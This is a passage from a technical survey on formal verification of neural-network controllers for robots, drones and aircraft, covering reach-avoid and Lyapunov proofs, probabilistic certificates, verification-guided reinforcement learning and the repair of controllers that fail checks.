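In one counterexample, the system has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It then tells the pilot to descend at the same rate, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. For each of the six unsafe networks, N³V listed every region of inputs with a bad advisory, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. An engineer could use these lists to retrain the network or decide where a backup system should take over.

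The two proofs establish less than "safe for unlimited time" suggests. They exclude the advisory "clear of conflict". When the group let the other aircraft climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks too. The previous advisory also determines which network is used, so a new advisory can switch the system to one of the six unsafe networks.

### When the model is wrong

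An invariant removes the time limit, but the proof still depends on every other assumption. Suppose the robot is travelling at its permitted 1.8 m/s on a wet floor that halves its braking to 1 m/s², and an obstacle comes into range just after a decision. The robot coasts for 0.18 metres, brakes over the remaining 0.82 and hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes braking of 2 m/s².

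Engineers can allow for some variation in advance. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved an envelope safe for a car on a single highway lane with another car ahead or behind. The car's reaction time and braking may vary within set limits, and the other car may change speed. The proof about the physics succeeded, but the two networks they checked did not obey the envelope, partly because the simulator used for training did not match the written description of the task. They tried to correct the mismatches and still found numerous counterexamples.

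The model also has to include disturbances such as wind. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin through random gusts, and it performed very well on average. Their verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space, because an unlikely gust could make it fail. If the model had left out wind, verification would not have revealed this.

Assumptions about sensing are probably the hardest to justify. Engineers can allow for a known error in a distance reading, but *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes realistic sensors as hard to model, especially when the environment disturbs them. Nobody has a formula for the image a camera will produce in each state. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains another network to imitate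 the camera, which results in a weaker guarantee that the title calls "semi-probabilistic".

Run-time monitors can detect some of these failures. Fulton and Platzer use two in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. The controller monitor checks that the envelope allows each action, and the model monitor checks that the machine then moved as the equations predict. If the robot brakes fully from 1.8 m/s, its speed after 0.1 seconds should be 1.6 m/s. On the wet floor it would be 1.7 m/s, and the model monitor would report a mismatch. The model monitor needs some tolerance for measurement error, or it will constantly raise false alarms.

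After a mismatch, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe. Fulton and Platzer's method then lets the controller choose any action, even one outside the envelope, and learn to steer back to conditions that the model describes. This reduced the number of unsafe states in a simple cruise-control simulation, though they call the experiments preliminary. Mitsch describes the more cautious option of switching to a fallback controller, as a shield does.

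Neither response helps the robot on the wet floor, because the problem shows up only when the robot brakes, and braking is already the best it can do. Mitsch suggests comparing safety margins in operation with those in training, which might give an earlier warning. For the robot, that would mean checking whether h falls during gentle stops on the same floor.

A monitor also depends on the robot's own sensors. If the lidar misses a glass door, the envelope allows the robot to keep driving and the measured speed matches the equations, so neither monitor flags a problem before the robot hits the glass.

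## Adding task completion to the specification

If the obstacles are fixed, a robot that never moves satisfies even a safety specification with no time limit. At zero speed, the braking robot's barrier function equals the distance to the obstacle, which stays constant. A verifier would therefore correctly accept a controller that keeps the robot parked. A useful robot could have the same certificate, so the certificate is no evidence that a robot can deliver a parcel.

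Adding "eventually" to the specification doesn't always help. The rule □◇charger only requires a robot to keep returning to its charger, so the robot can satisfy it by staying there. Manganaris and colleagues suggest combining the rule with a reward for other work, such as collecting objects, so the robot has to decide when to leave and come back. But a reward only encourages the work. To prove the robot does it, an engineer has to put the task into the formula, for example as □◇charger ∧ □◇shelf.

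### Reaching the goal by a deadline

A reach-avoid proof can use the same reachable sets as a safety proof, but it needs them to be more precise. A safety proof only requires the verifier's enlarged set to miss the unsafe set, while a completion proof requires the whole enlarged set to fit inside the goal. Suppose a robot's possible final positions span 30 centimetres, the goal is 40 centimetres wide, and the verifier's set is 50 centimetres wide. If the nearest obstacle is a metre away, the safety proof succeeds but the completion proof fails, even though every run ends in the goal.

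To limit this error, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) computes reachable sets forward from the start for most of the run and backward from the end for the last few steps, then compares the two where they meet.

With disturbances such as wind, the backward part differs for safety and completion. For safety, the verifier needs every state from which some disturbance could lead to a collision, and it is allowed to overestimate this set. For completion, it needs a set containing only states from which the robot reaches the goal under every disturbance. If the forward set lies inside this second set, every run is in the goal at the final step.

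FABRIC finds the collision set by starting with the whole operating range and repeatedly narrowing it. Finding the goal set takes more work. In the most successful variant, the tool samples states, keeps those that provably lead into the goal, and fits a box among them. Forward analysis then checks the whole box. If the check fails, the tool searches for a smaller box.

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) had outlined the strategy in January, before the group had results. It defined only one kind of backward set, the states that reach a target under every disturbance, and used it for collisions too. Under this definition, a state from which only some gusts cause a crash would count as safe. The later paper defines separate sets for reaching the target and for collisions.

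The FABRIC experiments used three problems from the yearly closed-loop competition, with newly trained controllers in three sizes. These are the times in seconds for the largest controllers:

| Problem | Steps, of which backward | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight | 20, 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Simple car | 50, 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
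| Aircraft attitude | 10, 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On the car problem, FABRIC checked each requirement more than seven times faster than a forward run. But a single forward run checks both requirements, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so its overall speedup was 3.7 times for this controller and about 2.2 times for the two smaller ones. On the cart and attitude problems, FABRIC took longer overall. Completion can also be harder to prove than safety, and on the attitude problem it took two and a half times as long.

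The comparison uses a precise but slow forward method from the same group. *Closing the Loop* reports that CORA needed only 13 seconds for the competition's own version of the car problem. The controllers and computers differ, but an engineer should probably try a fast forward tool first.

### Convergence from a region of attraction

A verifier can use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system settles at its goal, instead of following whole runs. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and its value falls at every step. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the goal.

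Even if V falls throughout a box, part of the box may lie outside this region, because the system can leave the box while V is falling. Take V = x² + 100y² on a box where x and y lie between −1 and 1. A step from (0, 0.9) to (2, 0) reduces V from 81 to 4, but the new state is outside the box, where the engineer has not checked that V falls. The engineer therefore certifies only the states where V is below its lowest value outside the box. Here that value is 1, and the certified region is a thin ellipse that covers 8% of the box. With V = x² + y², it would be a circle that covers 79%.

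A Lyapunov proof can also limit how long a system takes to reach its target. The version in the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ at each step. If κ is 0.1, V falls to a hundredth of its starting value within 44 steps, or 2.2 seconds for a controller that acts 20 times a second. Without such a rate, the proof may guarantee arrival but give no useful limit on the time.

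In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained small controllers together with several kinds of Lyapunov function. One kind, PLNet, is a network whose values always lie between two bowl-shaped functions, which keeps the certified region from becoming too thin. For a pendulum balanced upright, the region certified with PLNet had an average area of 821, in radians times radians per second, compared with 324 for the best alternative, a simple quadratic function. Tightening PLNet's two bounds increased the area to 1,511 in a single trial.

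A circle with an area of 821 would include angles more than two full turns from upright, but the pendulum is fairly easy to control because the motor can exert about eight times as much torque as gravity. On the other problem, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic formula certified more than twice as large an area as PLNet and took less than half the time. Both proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the goal, where V falls too slowly for the verifier to confirm the decrease, so they show that the system gets close to the goal but not that it settles exactly there.

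Larger systems are much harder to verify. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used three levels of checking: a formal proof, a gradient attack that searches for violations of the Lyapunov conditions, and simulation from random starting states.

| System | State variables | Strongest check passed | Time for formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
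| Pendulum, path following and two similar problems | 2 | Formal proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Formal proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Gradient attack | 58 hours, for a weaker claim |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Simulation | None |

The certified region for the pole was over 330 times larger than the best earlier result, but filled less than 1% of the space of states used in training. For the six-variable quadrotor, the estimated region was about 150,000 times larger than before. The group proved that the quadrotor never leaves a certain set of states, but could not prove that it converges. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, more than a million simulated runs converged, but long attacks often found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions.

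*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) gives a more optimistic range, stating that neural Lyapunov functions have been verified exactly for systems with six to twelve state variables. The number of variables alone doesn't indicate how large a region the proof covers, and the difficulty also depends on the type of model. Li, Zhong and colleagues worked with continuous motion, where the verifier has to bound how fast V changes, which is harder than comparing V at two successive steps. In the network verification competition, Ladner and colleagues include a quadrotor benchmark that avoids this difficulty by replacing the equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies to that network and not to the original equations.

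A certified region can also be smaller than the true region of attraction. For a controller that holds an iron ball in the air, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports that V falls over a larger area than the theory guarantees, and cites this as a sign that the true region is larger. The example of V = x² + 100y² shows why a falling V does not prove this.

Some tasks have no fixed goal state, such as flying along a route. For these tasks, engineers can prove contraction, meaning that different runs of the system get closer together over time, so the machine converges to any route it is physically able to follow. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves contraction over a region for a quadrotor with ten state variables, after about 11 minutes of training. The proof applies only inside that region,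 so it doesn't cover some simulated runs that left the region and came back.

### Success with a stated probability

In a noisy system, there may be no controller that guarantees success. An engineer can instead prove that the robot succeeds with at least a certain probability. According to *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the exact probability is generally intractable, so researchers look for certificates that give a lower bound on it.

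Many of these certificates are supermartingales, functions whose average value never rises from one step to the next. Suppose a robot is 3 metres from its goal, and there is a staircase behind it, 10 metres from the goal. At each step it moves 1 metre towards the goal with probability 0.8 and slips 1 metre back with probability 0.2. Let V = 3ˣ, where x is the distance to the goal. After one step, the average value of V is

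0.8 · 3ˣ⁻¹ + 0.2 · 3ˣ⁺¹ ≈ 0.87 · 3ˣ

V therefore falls by about 13% on average. It starts at 3³ and would be 3¹⁰ at the stairs, which is 2,187 times higher. If the probability of reaching the stairs were above 1/2,187, that outcome alone would push the average above its starting value, but the average can only fall. The robot also can't wander forever, because V is at least 3 until the robot reaches the goal, while the average keeps falling towards zero. The robot therefore reaches the goal with a probability of at least 99.95%.

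The same argument gives a deadline by showing that the robot has less than a 1% chance of still being on its way after 50 steps. The bound on falls is somewhat loose, since the true probability of reaching the stairs is about 0.006% and the certificate's bound is 0.046%.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a general version of this bound, 1 − 1/β, and trains a neural controller and its certificate together. In the example, β is 2,187. An engineer who needs a bound of only 95% can accept a β of 20, which should make a valid certificate easier to find.

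The proof depends on the noise model. If the robot slips back 30% of the time, 3ˣ rises on average and no longer works as a certificate. The robot still succeeds more than 99.7% of the time, and a certificate using 2ˣ proves a success rate of at least 99.2%. So a failed certificate may mean only that the engineer chose the wrong function. If the engineer measured the slipping on a dry floor and the robot works on a wet one, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the certificate was successful.

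*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows the certificate to change over time and covers both fixed deadlines and unlimited time, but it requires polynomial equations of motion. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives guarantees without a time limit for systems that make contact with their surroundings, provided the policy applied at each contact fits the certificate.

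### Deadlines in temporal logic

Tasks with several deadlines need a richer language, such as signal temporal logic. Suppose a robot must come within 0.5 metres of its goal in the next ten steps and always stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Its robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the formula, is

ρ = min(0.5 − closest distance to the goal, closest distance to an obstacle − 0.25)

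A run that gets within 0.3 metres of the goal and 0.4 metres of an obstacle has margins of 0.2 and 0.15, so ρ is 0.15. A robot that stays parked 5 metres from its goal has a ρ of at most −4.5 and fails.

Manganaris and colleagues describe a method for such formulas in which Hashemi and colleagues (2023) build a network that outputs ρ for each starting state. The network alternates copies of the controller with copies of a model of the machine, one pair for each step, and uses further units to calculate the margins. ReLU units can calculate these exactly, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). If a verifier proves that ρ is never negative, every run meets every deadline in the formula.

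The network grows with each step, so verifying a long deadline takes a lot of computation. The method also needs a model of the machine that a network verifier can handle. For other models, Hashemi and colleagues sample many starting states and estimate how fast ρ can change between them. If ρ is 0.15 at one start and changes by at most 3 per metre, every start within 5 centimetres also satisfies the formula. This is a proof only if the limit of 3 is proved rather than estimated from samples.

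The methods differ mainly in what they assume and what makes them fail:

| Method | Guarantee | What it needs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid analysis | Every start reaches the goal by a deadline | Equations of motion and bounds on disturbances | Errors grow with the number of steps and state variables |
| Lyapunov function | Every start in a region converges to the goal | A function that provably falls at each step | Full proofs become difficult beyond a few state variables, and the region may be small |
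| Probabilistic certificate | Success with at least a stated probability | An accurate model of the noise | A valid certificate may be hard to find, and its bound may be loose |
| Robustness network | Every start meets all deadlines in a formula | A model of the machine in network form | The network grows with the deadline |

### Proving completion or testing it

For most delivery robots, testing is probably the better way to measure completion. A late parcel is a nuisance, and the owner mainly wants to know how often it happens. A claim that the robot will complete its task from every start is false if it fails from just one, even if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. The claim can also be false for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as a locked door or a person standing in the corridor. The engineer would have to exclude each of these in the precondition.

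Tests also measure completion directly, while a working controller can fail certification. When Li, Zhong and colleagues left out the second stage of their training, every pole-balancing controller converged in the simulated runs, but none passed the formal check. Their million successful runs with the larger quadrotor are also strong evidence, because they put the failure rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence if the starts were a fair random sample.

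This reasoning fails when robots don't start from random positions. A robot that leaves the same dock every morning and gets stuck at the first corner fails every day, even if it succeeds from almost everywhere else. Trying again may not help. Amir and colleagues, for example, found endless turning in controllers with success rates of at least 96%.

Sometimes failing to finish is dangerous. A drone that hovers safely until its battery runs out will fall. The vancomycin property has a similar gap. A network that always outputs a dose of zero never pushes the concentration above the limit, but it leaves the infection untreated. In such cases, the proof should cover completion, though the requirement can be narrow. "Land before the battery falls below 10%" is easier to prove than "complete every delivery".

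An engineer can also divide the task between the two methods. A Lyapunov proof might cover only the last few metres before a docking station, where a small certified region is enough. Tests would then measure how often the robot reaches that region. This is easy to check in each run, because the robot is in the region when V is below the certified limit.

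## Training controllers to meet chosen properties

Amir and colleagues checked 780 Turtlebot networks, and only 2 satisfied all six properties, even though the training algorithm had penalised every collision. Training hundreds of networks and keeping the few that pass is an inefficient way to get a safe controller, so several groups have tried to build the properties into training.

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm runs a network in a simulator, scores each step with a reward and adjusts the network to increase that reward. The simplest way to add safety is to subtract a penalty after each accident, but then near misses don't affect training. With a hazard property, the algorithm can penalize risky behavior before an accident happens. Suppose the property forbids driving forward when the front reading is at most 0.05. When the robot's front reading is 0.03, the algorithm draws 100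 random inputs from the property's precondition and runs the network on each. If the network picks "forward" on 40 of them, the algorithm subtracts 0.4 from the reward, whether or not the robot hits anything.

In constrained methods, the engineer instead sets a limit per run, such as five collisions, and the algorithm raises the penalty as long as the average run exceeds that limit.

Under any of these methods, a network may still earn more reward overall by occasionally violating a property, so an engineer has to verify the finished network.

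### All, some or none of a list

The surgical experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* come close to directly testing how many properties to train on. In a simulated kidney operation, a robot arm approaches the fat covering a tumour, grips the fat and lifts it away. At each step, the arm's tip moves half a millimetre forward or back along each axis, or stays still. There are eleven properties, five for the approach and six for the lift, and each forbids moves across one edge of a safe workspace.

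The group trained policies with PPO and penalised them for crossing all, some or none of these edges. It then measured the formal violation rate for every property. The columns for trained and left-out properties below average the rates for single properties:

| Properties used in training | Rate on those properties | Rate on the left-out properties | Rate on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 3.1% | – | 3.1% |
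| Three for the approach | 0% | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| Two for the approach, one for the lift | 4.8% | 25.2% | 19.7% |
| Five for the lift | 0.3% | 27.7% | 15.2% |
| None | – | 27.0% | 27.0% |

The study's text reports 0% for the partly trained policies on the properties used in their training, but its table shows two exceptions, 14.3% for one edge in the approach and 1.6% for one edge in the lift.

Training on some of the listed properties did little to reduce violations of the rest. The partly trained policies broke the left-out properties on 20%, 25% and 28% of inputs, compared with 25%, 23% and 35% for the policy without safety training.

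Training on only some of the properties made violations at some other edges far more common. The policy trained on three approach properties violated a fourth on 100% of inputs, compared with 29.8% for the policy without safety training. Another policy learned to respect the upper limit along one axis during the lift but violated the lower limit on 100% of inputs. A network that always moves in the same direction along an axis would produce this pattern, because it would never cross one edge and would always head for the opposite one. The study suggests that the policies compensate in a similar way, but does not establish the cause.

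The policy trained on all eleven properties has an average violation rate of 3.1%, but this average obscures a rate of 24.4% for the edge next to the spinal column, which accounts for most of its violations. The policy trained on three approach properties, including this one, had a rate of 0% there. Training on a longer list can therefore weaken a controller on the property that matters most.

Stopping early was worse than leaving safety out. Halfway through training on all eleven properties, the average rate was 39.3%.

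The safety penalty had almost no effect on the task. The group started the arm from a grid of 25 positions and measured how much of the tumour a camera could see afterwards. The average was 0.41 after training with all the properties and 0.42 after training with none. The group did not report this figure for policies trained with only some of the properties, so those may have been better or worse at the operation.

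The three partial lists differ in length, difficulty and phase of the operation, so the experiment can't show whether a policy did well because its list was long or because its edges were easy to respect. The table also gives one figure per policy, with no spread across training runs.

### Penalties before and after a collision

Marchesini and colleagues compared a penalty for violating properties with a penalty for collisions. The collision penalty is broader because it counts every collision. The obstacles in these simulations are not solid, so a robot can drive through one to reach its goal sooner, incurring the collision penalty.

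The group trained each policy ten times and tested the best models in an arena they had not seen, with fixed and moving obstacles of various shapes:

| Training | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| PPO with a property penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| Constrained PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

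Compared with plain PPO, training with the property penalty cut collision cost by about two thirds but reached 23% fewer goals. The constrained method had the highest collision cost per goal of the four methods.

The property penalty was practical only because the group estimated violations from samples. A thousand estimates would take about a minute, compared with almost two days for a thousand exact calculations with ProVe. The small error in the estimates hardly matters for a training signal.

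The finished policies were still far from satisfying the properties. After training among fixed obstacles, the policies with the property penalty drove forward on 23% of the inputs where the property forbids it, turned left on 46% of the inputs where that is forbidden, and turned right on 42%. The rates for plain PPO were 25%, 49% and 50%. Both kinds of policy would fail verification, although one collided much less than the other in the test arena. Among moving obstacles, the property penalty cut the rates for forbidden turns to about 5%, but the collision penalty did almost as well, and the rate for driving forward barely changed.

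The width of the precondition also affected training. One version of the penalty used a small interval of the same width for every input, and another let the goal lie anywhere, as the lidar property does. Both versions produced better policies than the collision penalty. The wider version did best, probably because a penalty that covers every goal position also discourages driving into an obstacle when the goal is somewhere new.

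Unlike a collision penalty, a property penalty gives the algorithm information about which readings are dangerous, and it takes effect before the robot touches anything. A simple penalty for being close to an obstacle would also take effect before contact, but none of the four methods used one, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the properties themselves.

### Collecting properties during training

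Marchesini and colleagues wrote properties by hand, but these missed many unsafe states, so the group also generated a property whenever the robot entered an unsafe state. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) presents CROP, a method that needs no hand-written properties.

When the robot collides, CROP takes the readings from one step earlier and puts a narrow interval around each. It then adds a property that forbids the action the robot took when the readings fall within those intervals. If it already has a similar property for the same action, it merges the two. For example, the intervals [0.02, 0.05] and [0.03, 0.06] become [0.02, 0.06]. Properties stay separate if they describe clearly different situations, such as an obstacle on the left and one on the right. CROP clears its list of properties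 at the start of each run so that it doesn't grow too long.

The group trained Turtlebot policies with 21 lidar beams and six possible actions. This table gives their average formal violation rate on five hand-written properties, after training among fixed obstacles, and their results in an unfamiliar arena:

| Training | Formal violation rate | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 52% | 8.4 | 2.4 |
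| Penalty on hand-written properties | 38% | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Penalty on CROP's properties | 35% | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Constrained PPO | 44% | 4.0 | 2.1 |

In the top two rows, training on hand-written properties gave a lower violation rate than training with the collision penalty, but about 35 times the collision cost. This contradicts Marzari and colleagues' claim that fewer violations translate into fewer collisions. The standard deviation across the ten training runs was 28.6, too small for a single bad run to explain the difference.

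The likely reason is that training penalized this policy only when a hand-written property applied, so in any other situation it could drive through an obstacle without a penalty. Marchesini and colleagues, who added generated properties to the hand-written ones, did not see this problem, though their arena and sensors were different. An engineer who trains on a list of hazards should probably keep the collision penalty as well, so that every accident is penalized.

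The paper also converts differences in violation rates into numbers of collisions, describing a drop of 0.09 percentage points as "180 fewer collisions". These 180 are randomly sampled inputs on which the network would have chosen a forbidden action, and the robot may never encounter any of them.

### Safe single actions and collision rates

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to meet a fairly broad requirement and then checked a narrower one. Their training method, VIA, counts the steps each run spends within half a metre of an obstacle and limits the average count over the worst tenth of runs. Most constrained methods limit the average over all runs, which can hide a few very bad ones.

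After training, a verifier called POLAR bounds the speeds and turning rates that the network could choose if each input were wrong by up to 0.01. He and colleagues then pick nine actions from this range, simulate one step with each, and count the state as safe if the robot hits nothing. The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass. They say that only the bounds on the actions are proved, and that the nine simulated steps are not a proof about the closed loop.

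Two of the methods they compared with VIA were TD3, which has no safety constraint, and RCPO, which penalises average cost:

| Controller | Success rate | Collision rate | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, simulation | 76.7% | 15.0% | 98.4% |
| RCPO, simulation | 90.0% | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| VIA, simulation | 98.3% | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| VIA, physical robot | 90.0% | 8.0% | 99.2% |

TD3 collided almost four times as often as RCPO but had a higher safety rate. One reason may be that the safety rate is an average over states, while the collision rate counts runs. A run contains about 90 states on average, so even a safety rate of 98.4% leaves one or two failed states per run, and one is enough for a crash. A run that ends in an early crash also adds few states to the average, while a run in which the robot wanders safely until the time limit can add as many as 300.

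The comparison uses five training runs per method and ten routes, so the exact gap between TD3 and RCPO is uncertain. The result on the physical robot is more convincing. Over 500 trials, VIA's collision rate was nearly five times its rate in simulation, but its safety rate hardly changed, which makes the safety rate a poor guide to collisions. He and colleagues instead present the stable safety rate as evidence that the safety margins carried over to the real world.

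VIA didn't have to trade success for safety. When the group changed the limit from the worst 90% of runs to the worst 10%, the success rate rose from 86% to 98.3% and the collision rate fell from 12% to 1.7%. A collision ends the run in this simulator, so avoiding collisions also helps the robot reach its goal. Marchesini and colleagues found that in arenas with the same rule, the property penalty led to at least as many goals as other methods did. How much safety appears to reduce success therefore depends partly on whether robots can drive through obstacles in the simulator.

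### Training for many steps at once

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, put a closed-loop verifier inside the training loop to train a controller for a general specification such as "stay out of the unsafe set for 50 steps". A penalty on single decisions doesn't train a controller for this kind of specification.

The method starts with a controller from ordinary safe training and divides the starting states into cells. The verifier computes where each cell can lead after one step. If any of the resulting sets overlaps the unsafe set, the algorithm penalises the overlap and trains further. It then repeats this for two steps, three steps and so on. It also keeps a list of cells that came close to the unsafe set at earlier stages and continues to train on them, because training for step 40 could otherwise make the controller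 unsafe at step 10.

If some cells still fail at the end, the algorithm trains extra controllers for them. Where the machine starts then determines which controller it uses. The tasks below needed up to four controllers each, but the paper's main results do not give a number for the three-dimensional drone.

The penalty uses the verifier's enlarged sets, so training can reduce it either by making the controller safer or by making it easier to analyse. A controller can behave safely and still be hard to analyse. For example, one rival method's drone controller stayed safe for 50 steps from 99.3% of sampled starts, but the verifier could not prove 50-step safety for any part of the starting region.

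Wu and colleagues compared their method with five others. The best rival in each column is not always the same one:

| Task | Steps verified from every start, best rival | Steps verified, new method | Average reward, best rival | Average reward, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
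| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

In the three middle tasks, the longer guarantee barely reduced reward. Reward fell by 16% for the three-dimensional drone, though the averages come from only ten runs and their spreads overlap. It fell by 44% in lane following, a large drop for a small gain in safety. The competing method with the highest reward, RESPO, was already verifiably safe for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region. An engineer who can keep the car out of the remaining 0.2% may be better off with RESPO and a slightly smaller certified region.

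The proofs cover between 3% and 16% of each 500-step run. Wu and colleagues found no failures in full runs from ten million sampled starting states, but the steps beyond the verified ones were only tested, not proven safe. The proofs also rely on a ReLU network to model the machine's dynamics.

The comparison changes both the training method and the length of the guarantee, so it doesn't show how much reward is lost because of the longer guarantee alone. The results also don't show whether these controllers satisfy hazard properties on readings they never encounter. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would need to train the same network with the same algorithm, once against a single-step property and once against a 50-step specification. They would then need to check both controllers against both requirements and count collisions and completed tasks.

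Shen and Chou train controllers without specifying an unsafe set, using a penalty that grows with the total width of the reachable set. In tests on 1,000 random starting sets, this made the reachable sets much smaller and tracking only slightly worse. Such a controller should be easier to verify against requirements that an engineer adds later. The penalty does not guarantee safety, because even a very small reachable set can overlap an obstacle.

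### Unknown dynamics and goals

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of training to machines without a known model. They train a network to predict the machine's motion, then measure its prediction errors in 1,000 recorded runs. The verifier enlarges each predicted state into a set, using an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. Training rewards a controller for keeping these sets safe over more and more steps.

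The result is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe:

P(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

Here N is the number of test starts and v is the share of them that pass the check. The bound allows for a probability α that the prediction errors are too large and a probability δ that the test starts are unrepresentative. The experiments use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every start passes, the bound is about 0.97 · 0.9 · 0.95, or 83%. Reaching 99% would require a much smaller α and δ, which would widen the error bounds and make the check harder to pass.

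On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the new method gave useful guarantees for at least 50 steps, while the five rival methods gave none beyond 20. On the drone tasks, Ma and colleagues found that drones trained with two of the rivals, including RESPO, essentially stayed in place and earned almost no reward, though these rivals had seemed to do just as well as the new method. In some other tasks, rivals earned more reward than the new method but had very poor safety.

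The stationary drone would fail a reach-avoid specification, which also requires reaching a target. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to drive a simulated car to a target area between obstacles. They planned one safe path, then worked backward from the target to compute a set of states around each point on the path. From every state in one set, some permitted action leads into the next set despite disturbances. They trained the network to find such an action, with a heavy penalty if the car would land outside the next set.

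The sets prove that a good action exists, but the network may not choose it. Xu and colleagues therefore tested the network in 1,000 simulated runs for each of three starting areas, and every run succeeded. They report 99.9% confidence that a future run will succeed, but that figure is an average over many repetitions of the whole test. A single batch of 1,000 successful runs rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

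They did not attempt a full proof because reachability tools struggle with so many steps. But their construction may need only one-step checks. If a verifier could show that the network sends every state in each set into the next one, every run from the first set would reach the target safely, as the reach-avoid specification requires. Each check covers only one step of a car with three state variables, though some might be difficult because one layer of the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the state.

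## Repairing or overriding a controller that fails verification

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 networks to steer an agent past obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world, and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but all five failed verification. An engineer with such a network can change it, override some of its actions while it runs, or decide that the failure doesn't matter.

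### Is the failure real, reachable and avoidable?

When the property covers a single decision, the engineer can check the counterexample by running the network on it. A closed-loop analysis takes more work, because an overlap with the unsafe set may appear only because the verifier overestimates which states the system can reach. Kresse and colleagues re-check a suspicious step by cutting the time between two decisions into 100 slices instead of 10, and by separating sets that the verifier had merged to save computation. If the overlap disappears, the controller does not need to be repaired for that step.

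A real counterexample may still involve a state the robot never reaches. If a closed-loop verifier shows that the robot can't reach that state, the engineer can leave the network unchanged, as long as the assumed starting states and dynamics are right. Logs of ordinary runs are weaker evidence that a state is unreachable, since they miss rare situations.

Some failures are also impossible for any controller to prevent, such as an object flying into a car. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) therefore call a state a "bug" only if the controller can become unsafe from there but another controller would certainly stay safe. If a car accelerates into a wall, its state when it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, though the turn itself may have been fine. The engineer needs to find the "fault", the decision that takes the system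 from a state where some controller can still guarantee safety to one where no controller can.

The fault can come well before the crash. Take the robot that drives at 2 m/s, decides four times a second, and brakes at 2 m/s² only when an obstacle is within 0.5 metres:

| Distance | Action | Distance needed to stop | Could braking now prevent the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | Coast | 1 m | Yes |
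| 0.9 m | Coast | 1 m | No |
| 0.4 m | Brake | 1 m | No |

The robot hits the obstacle just after its third decision, but the error was in the first. The third decision was correct, so a repair method that examines only the last step before the crash would find nothing to improve.

Jain and colleagues look for faults by working backward through a failed run and searching for a safe alternative at each state. They tested this method on neural controllers for puzzles, transport tasks and standard control problems. Their best search found at least one fault in 86% of the failed runs, and almost always exactly one. A run that starts where safety is possible and ends in an unsafe state must contain a fault, so in the other 14%, either safety was impossible from the start or the search didn't finish.

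Changing a single decision per run did not fix a considerable share of the bugs, because the original controller takes over again afterwards and may head for the same wall.

### Why retraining can add failures

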